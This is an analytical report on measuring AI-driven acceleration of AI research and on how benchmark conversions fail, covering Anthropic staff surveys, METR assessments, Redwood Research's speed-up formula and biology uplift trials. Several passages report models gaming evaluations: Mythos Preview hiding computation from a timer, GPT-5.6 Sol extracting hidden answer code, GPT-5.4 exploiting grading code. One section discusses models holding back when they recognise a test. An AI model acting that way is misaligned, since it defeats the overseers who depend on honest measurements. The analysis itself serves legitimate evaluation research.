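Because slopes take time to measure and are ambiguous, Anthropic also looks for signs that AI can do its researchers' work. It used to rely on a set of timed research tasks, and a model that failed them could be considered safe, but strong models no longer fail. On one task, making language model training faster, a 4-fold speed-up was the threshold for four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. In some runs, which Anthropic excluded, it also cheated in new ways, such as moving computation to where the timer did not count it. Opus 5 beat the company's human standard on all but two of the tasks, and the tasks no longer affect Anthropic's verdict.

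Anthropic came to rely partly on staff surveys. For its February 2026 risk report, it asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

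The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers, because its key table was about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted five employees who had at first given more worrying answers and asked them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said so. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but following up only on worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring.

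METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even if no researcher could be replaced. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and Opus 4.6's months of public use. It advised Anthropic to add an answer option such as "below 1%" to its survey, include more people and track earlier signs, such as the efficiency of its algorithms.

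For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but this time it did not. It gave the survey less weight than the judgement of the officer responsible for its scaling policy, who concluded from daily use that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The company conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this conclusion.

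Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI assists with, but that share is hard to convert into a speed-up. Suppose AI took over a quarter of a laboratory's research work and required no human time to do it. Staff could then finish the same work in three-quarters of the time, a speed-up of 1.33 times, but only if the AI's quarter was worth doing and would otherwise have taken a quarter of staff time. Redwood Research points out that AI could do 90% of the work and still be far less useful than making everyone ten times as fast.

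### Converting faster staff into faster progress

When Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, the average answer was about 4 times. The company concluded that this sped up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

Redwood Research did the conversion in public. It defines the labour speed-up L strictly: having AI's help is as good as having everyone work L times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, with no AI at all. Faster staff still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. If computing power stays the same, research speeds up by L raised to the power 0.55. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. So

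$$\text{overall pace} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If L is 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the rate of overall progress requires an L of about 5.3.

The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to all three.

| Labour speed-up | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
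|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Needed for a doubling | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's claim that progress doubles only at a 40-times speed-up would require an exponent of about 0.25 in this formula, which is below Redwood Research's range. Anthropic did not publish its own conversion. Its claim could still be consistent with Redwood Research's range if the survey measured something looser than L. Respondents may have estimated how long their current tasks would take without AI, including many they would never have started without it. Redwood Research estimated the true labour speed-up at about 1.55 times, which gives an overall pace of progress of 1.2 times, and complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the survey had asked.

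### The readings of autumn 2026

By September, the estimates were rising. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

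An R of 1.9 is much stronger evidence of a lasting change than Mythos Preview was. A jump of 5.8 points would have left R at about 1.4 after a year. An R of 1.9 means the company finished the year about 12 points above its old trend, if that trend was still 13.6 points a year. The investigators could see this because they had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos.

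Staff using the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Redwood Research's formula, that would give a pace of 2.9, well above the measured 1.9. The same formula gives a pace of 1.9 for a labour speed-up of only about 4.7. Part of the difference arises because the slope averages over a year in which the models kept improving. The rest may be exaggeration, since METR's earlier experiments found that developers judge AI's effect on their own speed poorly.

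Whether 1.9 crosses the threshold depends on how one reads the threshold. If AI must account for a full doubling by itself, the central estimate falls short. For example, if AI caused 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.54, or to 2.08 at the top of METR's interval. The July wording requires only that an acceleration be dramatic and probably related to automation, so the whole 1.9 counts. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed.

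Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and it applies to almost any good evidence about this threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

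Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a filing for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

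Relying on a forecast is a sensible way around the delay in the slope if the company makes the forecast early enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which would make the announcement almost four months late.

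## When new models differ from those the conversion was fitted on

Anthropic based its November announcement on what it expected from future models. Converting one test score into another also relies on an expectation about new models, though a smaller one, because analysts fit the conversion to older models and then apply it to a new one. The conversion can fail if the new model scores beyond the range of the older ones, if its proxy score no longer relates to the target quantity in the same way, or if testers ran the test differently.

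### Three sources of error

In the conversion of Ho and colleagues, the logarithm of a model's time horizon is a straight line in its capability, a + bC. For a new model, the error in the converted value is

$$\text{error} = \big[a + bC - g(C)\big] + b\,t + b\,u$$

Here C is the capability the new model would have shown with the same kind of training and testing as the older models, and g(C) is the logarithm of the true horizon at that capability. The term t is how much training has raised the proxy score beyond the model's ability at the target, and u is the effect of a different test set-up. A positive total means the reading is too high.

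The term in brackets is the range error. It is small among the fitted models if the line fits them well, but beyond them it can make the reading too high or too low. For example, if horizons double every 5 index points up to 155 but every 10 points after that, a model at 165 gets a reading twice as high as it should be. If they double every 2.5 points after 155, the reading is a quarter of what it should be.

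Even if the line stays straight, nobody knows its slope exactly, and that matters more the further the analyst extends it. For n fitted models with a typical scatter of s, the standard error of a prediction is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(C-\bar C)^2}{\sum (C_i-\bar C)^2}}$$

If a conversion is fitted on 15 models spread evenly in capability from 1.60 to 2.65, with a scatter of a factor of 1.7, its predictions in the middle of that range are typically off by a factor of 1.7. The typical error grows to a factor of 2.1 at a capability of 3.3, and to 3.0 at 4.4, the level that Ho and colleagues forecast for 2028.

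If the relation between the proxy and the target changes, the converted reading will be too high when developers have trained for the proxy, and too low when the model is better at the target than its general score suggests. The reading for Claude Opus 4 is too low, since the formula gives 43 minutes and METR measured 101. That gap is what we would see if the general score understated the model's ability at METR's tasks by 0.23 units.

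A new model's reading is too high if it had better tools or more attempts than the older models, and too low if it had worse tools or ran out of budget. The slope in Ho and colleagues' formula is 3.69, so a set-up that adds 0.2 to the measured capability roughly doubles the converted horizon.

These errors can also cancel. If training adds 0.2 and a poor set-up takes 0.2 away, the conversion gives the right answer by accident, so one successful prediction is weak evidence that it works.

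### The prediction for Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview provided an unplanned test of a conversion beyond the range it was fitted on. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* took the models' index scores from a chart Anthropic had published and converted them into time horizons before METR had released a measurement. For Mythos Preview, the predicted horizons were 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

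In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos's 50% horizon was "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source.

The predicted 40.3 hours is inside METR's interval, but that doesn't settle whether it was right. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and the longest takes 30, so METR couldn't test the model on 40-hour tasks. The prediction came with a warning about this and a suggestion to compare the 80% figures.

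On that comparison, the conversion was too high by a factor of 1.8. It implied that the 80% horizon had grown 4.7-fold since Claude Opus 4.6, whereas METR's figures show 2.7-fold growth. The difference is a little under one doubling. At Epoch AI's rate of about 5 index points per doubling, a 4-point error in the index score would produce an error of this size.

The 80% result also hints at the 50% horizon. If Mythos Preview's success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's did, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 31 hours. If it falls more steeply, as the two predictions imply, the 50% horizon is about 23 hours. Both estimates are above 16 hours and below 40, so the prediction of 40.3 hours was probably too high, though this reasoning relies on the logistic curve, which fits imperfectly.

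This miss is not enough to conclude that the relation between the index and time horizons bends at the top. METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, so a miss by a factor of 1.8 could be chance. METR also tested an early version of the model in March, while Anthropic's index score may be for the version it announced in April. METR suspects that errors in its human task times make 80% horizons roughly 20% too low, but this explains little of the miss, because the horizons used to fit the line are probably too low for the same reason.

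The result shows that a good fit among old models is little evidence of how well the line will predict a new one. The 50% line had an R² above 0.99. If the 80% line had fitted equally well, and the models' horizons had a standard deviation of a factor of four, predictions should typically have been within about 15%.

Other analysts converted Mythos Preview's scores at around the same time. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared combined benchmark scores with METR's horizons. A fit to the 14 reasoning models in the data had an R² of 0.977 and predicted about 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* scaled up Opus 4.6's 12 hours to account for the apparent jump in capability and predicted 87 hours. The highest of the three predictions is more than five times the lowest.

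Part of the disagreement comes from the models at the top of the fitted range, which influence an extrapolation most and have the least certain horizons. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Scaling up from 5 or 66 hours instead of 12 would change the 87-hour figure to 36 or about 480 hours.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites one piece of evidence for a horizon above 40 hours. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. But with three tasks, the 95% interval for the success rate is 9% to 99%.

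The same index conversion predicted 18.8 hours and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR lists that model among the recent ones it has no horizon for.

### Splitting the models by date

Ho and colleagues checked their conversion on models they had left out of the fit, but they chose those models at random. Both groups therefore included older and newer models, and most of the models in the check had close neighbours in the fit. The check tests whether the conversion works for models that fall between known ones, but a developer needs to know whether it works for the next model.

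In an invented example, ten models, released in order, have capabilities from 1 to 10. Horizons double with each point up to 7, but above 7 each doubling takes two points. If an analyst happens to leave out models 2, 5, 6 and 9 and fits a line to the rest, the line predicts those four with an R² of 0.98, and the worst prediction is off by a factor of 1.3. But the same line puts an eleventh model's horizon 1.9 times too high. If the analyst had fitted models 1 to 7 and predicted the last three, the predictions would have been too high by factors of 1.4, 2 and 2.8, which would have made the bend obvious.

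A rough split by date is possible with published figures. Lee gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024. Ho and colleagues put these models' capabilities at 1.60 and 2.28 (the latter at o1's high reasoning setting). A line through the two points makes these predictions for models released in 2025:

| Model | Capability | Predicted (minutes) | METR, 228 tasks | Too low by a factor of |
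|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 33 | 60 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 37 | 101 | 2.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 87 | 121 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 140 | 214 | 1.5 |

A line fitted to two points is unreliable, and METR may have run o1 at a different setting, but the errors are still informative. All four predictions are too low, whereas the 80% prediction for Mythos Preview was too high, so always adjusting in the same direction would not correct for extrapolation. The two largest errors are for the Claude models, whose capabilities are slightly below o1's. These models are newer but within the fitted range, so the errors probably come from a change in the relation. Splitting the data by date can reveal errors from both extrapolation and a changed relation.

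Ho and colleagues did use a cut-off date in another check, in which they extended the trend in the best models' capability from September 2024. The trend slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They had picked that date as close to the worst case, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model, a type that barely existed at the cut-off. This tests how well capability can be forecast from time, but not whether the conversion from capability to horizon would have held.

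### Training for the test and specialisation

Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is easy to apply when a computer can check the answers, so it favours coding and mathematics over work such as choosing a research direction. If a conversion uses a checkable proxy to estimate a target that involves judgement, this training makes the reading too high.

METR's latest results suggest that newer models' gains on checkable tasks may not extend equally to judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents new tests that include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress continued on the checkable tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its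 staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR had already warned that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. Weak results on judgement don't prove that the relation between coding and judgement has changed, since older models may have been equally weak at judgement relative to their coding. To show a change, researchers would need to run the same judgement tasks on those older models.

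Specialisation changes the relation without anyone aiming at a particular test. Claude models did better than the common scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in nearly the same data, which he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A conversion could include it:

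$$\ln h = a + bC + dS$$

where S is the model's position on the second dimension. This should correct the low readings for Claude models on METR's mostly software tasks. It also means estimating one more number from about two dozen models, and it will not help with the next kind of specialisation.

The relation can also vary with the subject. METR found time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 1 to 3 minutes for visual computer use. A developer that used the software figure for such tasks would greatly overestimate the model's capability.

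Differences between families of models show up in individual questions as well. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by performance on a test and collected 20 answers from each model to every question. They then flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of questions when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family. That 3.8% is about what chance alone could produce, since their method allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%. They flagged 28% when they used a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-based models.

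A question that cleanly separates strong from weak models in one family may not do so across families, and a scale fitted to one developer's models may not carry over to another's. The rate depends on the test. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it stayed between 4% and 8% for every group of models, while on GPQA it was around half in all of them.

### Leaked questions

If a model saw a share c of a test's questions and answers in training and remembers them all, and would have answered a share p of them correctly anyway, its score is

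$$c + (1-c)\,p$$

A model that would score 60% on a test with no leaked questions scores 68% if a fifth of the questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. On a test with a slope of 2, this adds 0.17 to the model's estimated capability, which makes its predicted horizon 1.9 times as long under Ho and colleagues' formula. Combining dozens of tests into an index dilutes the effect of a leak in one test, but not the effect of leaks in most of them.

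The usual check compares a model's scores on public questions with its scores on held-out ones that the developer has never seen. METR's comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 was inconclusive because a few tasks caused almost all of the drop when METR excluded the public ones.

A gap between public and held-out scores can also arise because the held-out questions are harder. Older models that trained before the public questions appeared show how much harder:

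$$\text{excess} = (\text{public} - \text{held-out})_{\text{new}} - (\text{public} - \text{held-out})_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose a new model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the held-out ones, while an old model scores 60% and 52%. The new model's gap is 15 points and the old model's is 8, so the excess is 7. With 100 questions in each set, the 95% interval for the excess is about 18 points either way, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing an excess of 7 points from chance takes roughly 650 questions in each set. Tests built from long tasks, such as METR's, have far fewer.

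To keep its private tasks secret, METR will run openly available models on them only through providers that promise not to store the data.

### Cheating changes the score

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a reading can depend on scoring. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR (2026) reported three results:

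| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The figures differ because no one knows what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a 16-hour task, solves it honestly three times, cheats three times and fails twice. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 38%, and counting it as success gives 75%. If s is the share of honest successes and c the share of attempts with cheating, the model's success rate without cheating would lie between s and s + c. Discarding the attempts with cheating gives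 s/(1 − c), here 60%. That is correct only if the model would have solved the task equally often on the attempts where it cheated. It may well cheat more when it is stuck, in which case 60% is too high. In this example, how the cheating is counted determines whether the 50% horizon is above or below 16 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. This method will most likely give too low a reading if reviewers catch the cheating, but any cheating they miss raises the reading. METR searches run records automatically and by hand, and several people review anything suspicious.

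The choice of how to count cheating had made less difference a few months earlier. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a secondhand account, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours by the standard rules and 13 hours when successful cheating counted. That is a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the second factor is only a rough indication because a horizon over 270 hours is far outside METR's range. If a conversion was fitted to models that rarely cheated, it is unclear what its results mean for a model that cheats often.

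METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable fallback, but it assumes that the model's other scores relate to its research ability in the same way as older models' scores did.

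### One model under two harnesses

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it work through many steps. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, under two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

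If we assume that ARC-AGI-3 has the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the two scores are 30 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much of the 30-point gap comes from the near-perfect score, where conversions are least reliable. A score of 99% would have reduced the gap to 19 points.

A better set-up raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's cybersecurity test from 5% to 100%, and most of the gain came from the harness rather than from extra attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that, with the better harness, the model reached 71% in a single attempt at each flaw and 100% with several attempts.

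Some software changes matter less than this. METR's move to new evaluation infrastructure in January 2026 accounted for only a small share of the changes in its horizons. The conversions also included data from different set-ups from the start, because METR slightly modified its harness for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that many programmers use, and credits such software with much of the practical progress of 2025. METR's description of its methods now lists both among the harnesses it may choose after trying them on a small set of practice tasks.

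A plain harness can understate what a model can do, because an attacker or a research team will use the best harness available. But analysts fitted the conversion to scores from a plain harness, so a score from a better one doesn't belong in it. A developer should therefore run both, using the plain-harness score in the conversion and the best score as direct evidence of what the model can do. If the gap between them is much larger than it was for earlier models, the converted value is probably too low for people who will use the better harness.

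### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. This alone does not mean the model held back, and METR did not claim that it had.

If a model with a true success rate of p held back on a share q of its attempts, its measured success rate would be p(1 − q). With a true rate of 60% and a q of 25%, the measured rate would be 45%. The converted reading would be too low, and a wider confidence interval would not correct it, because the error is always downward. Running more attempts would reduce random error but not this bias.

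Older models were presumably less able to recognise tests, so test recognition had little effect on the scores used to fit the conversion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. This can reveal a drop that is even across questions, which a check for odd answer patterns would miss. A new model has no earlier estimate, but testers can compare it with its predecessor if they assume it is at least as able.

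### Checking before converting

The simplest check is the residual, the gap between a model's actual and predicted scores. In an earlier example, a model scored 88% on test X, which gave a predicted score of 18% on test Y. If it actually scores 45% on Y, and earlier models typically missed their predictions by 6 points, the residual is 27 points, four and a half times the usual size. Testers should then look for leaks, specialisation or a change in the set-up before they convert either score into anything else, since averaging the two would hide the problem.

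Residuals cannot reveal a shift that affects every test alike. If a better harness raises all of a model's scores, or the model holds back equally on every test, the scores still agree with one another and the common scale places the model higher or lower. Developers need an outside measurement, such as a trial with human participants, to detect such a shift.

Developers can check for the remaining errors by publishing each prediction before the measurement, as happened with Mythos Preview, and recording how far off it was. They can then use this record to set the width of the error band. Suppose predictions for new models have typically been off by a factor of 2, not the 1.7 that the scatter among old models suggests. If the threshold is an eight-hour horizon and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at a predicted 2.5 hours instead of 3.3.

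When a new model is too far beyond the models a conversion was fitted on, it is better not to convert its score at all. METR follows this rule when it gives no precise horizon above 16 hours. As Lee explains, a test needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, or nothing bounds the estimate from above. But refusing to convert for any model beyond the fitted ones would be useless, because a new frontier model is nearly always slightly beyond them. A workable limit is the longest step over which past predictions have held up. The Mythos Preview prediction went from a measured 12 hours to 40, and the half that could be tested was too high by a factor of 1.8, so a step of that size already needs a wide margin.

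A model may be above the threshold even if the evaluator refuses to convert its result. If the threshold were an eight-hour horizon, METR's result for Mythos Preview would show that the model had reached it, because the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours. If the threshold were 24 hours, the result would not settle whether the model had reached it, and the developer would have to add safeguards or find tasks long enough for the model to fail.

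## When the test setting differs from the real one

Longer tasks would show how far a new model's skill extends inside a test, but not what people achieve with the model outside it, which is what most thresholds are about. Outside the test, users may misread the model's answers, experiments fail, colleagues have to approve the work, and no program can mark the result. Researchers have compared models' performance in tests and in real use only a few times, and in most of those cases much of the apparent gain disappeared in real use.

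### Why two strong links can make a weak chain

Suppose that, across a set of models, a test correlates at 0.8 with an ability, and the ability correlates at 0.6 with a real outcome. It is tempting to conclude that the test predicts the outcome fairly well. In fact, the correlation between test and outcome can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.96:

$$r_{TO} = r_{TA}\,r_{AO} + \rho\,\sqrt{(1-r_{TA}^2)(1-r_{AO}^2)}$$

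T is the test, A is the ability and O is the outcome. The partial correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the parts of T and O that A does not explain. It can take any value from −1 to 1. With these numbers, the product and the square root both equal 0.48, so the result can range from 0 to 0.96.

The correlation is 0.48 only if ρ is zero, which requires the other factors that affect the test score to be unrelated to the other factors that affect the outcome. They are often related. Models that read images well might do better on a virology test with pictures and also give better help to a novice who photographs a dish of cells, which would make ρ positive. Training that makes answers more technical might raise scores on expert-written questions but make the answers harder for a novice to follow, which would make ρ negative.

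Two positive links between a test and an outcome guarantee a positive correlation only if their squares add up to more than 1. Links of 0.8 and 0.6 fall just short, since 0.64 plus 0.36 is exactly 1. If the parts the links leave unexplained are unrelated, the overall correlation is 0.48, but even then the test accounts for only 23% of the variation in the outcome. Longer chains are worse. Three links of 0.8 give 0.51 under the same assumption, but without it the correlation could be as low as −0.35.

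### Drugs that calmed the heart and raised the death rate

Medical researchers have long worked with this problem, because a trial that waits for deaths can take years. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, which responds sooner. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate must meet before it can replace the real outcome:

$$P(O \mid S, Z) = P(O \mid S)$$

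For a surrogate to stand in for the outcome, the treatment must change the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient had should not help them predict the outcome any better.

The standard cautionary example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991. Heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been giving them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, had improved. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

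The drugs did reduce extra beats, and people with fewer extra beats did live longer. But having few extra beats didn't indicate the same low risk in a patient on the drugs, because the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms in another way.

For AI tests, the same condition requires that two models with equal scores on a biology test help a novice equally, whether their scores come from broad skill or from practice on similar questions. It also requires that two equally good written plans succeed equally often in the laboratory, whether or not a model helped write them. Checking either claim requires measuring the real outcome, or something much closer to it than a written test.

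### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

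Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

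Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

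Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models help at all. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes better use of the data.

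The result neither confirms nor rules out a worrying uplift, because the interval includes one as well as no effect and some harm to performance. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true figure is above 2. A developer that set its threshold at a doubling, and considered a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, should act once that chance exceeds 4.8%. At 13%, it would have to add safeguards even though the trial's main result showed no benefit.

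The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. The researchers had planned for 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group. Subject experts and forecasters with good records had also expected models to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Experts of this kind supply many of the numbers in models of expected harm, so their error here is a reason to doubt those numbers too.

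An uplift of 1.42 on one task is also weak evidence about the uplift for a whole attack. If three tasks in a row each gained that much independently, the combined uplift would be 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, probably because the models helped unevenly.

The setting could bias the result either way. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home, and a determined attacker might keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Ho and Berg had warned of both kinds of error before the trial began. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

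### The same models on written tests

Written tests of the models in the trial would have led most readers to expect a large effect. OpenAI's o3 had scored twice as high as expert virologists on the virology questions, and in Anthropic's trial Claude Opus 4 had multiplied the scores of written plans by about 2.5.

Part of the gap comes from who asks the questions. Experts wrote the virology test in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models often produced incorrect sequences. Participants with models sent their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often.

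Another part is physical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows better than text how to handle cells. Some tests have little to do with laboratory work. Ho and Berg describe one in which the model must find artificial errors inserted into public laboratory protocols, although an attacker could download the correct protocol.

The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have closed the gap.

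### Code written and software released

There is far more data from software on how gains shrink between a task and a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

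| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

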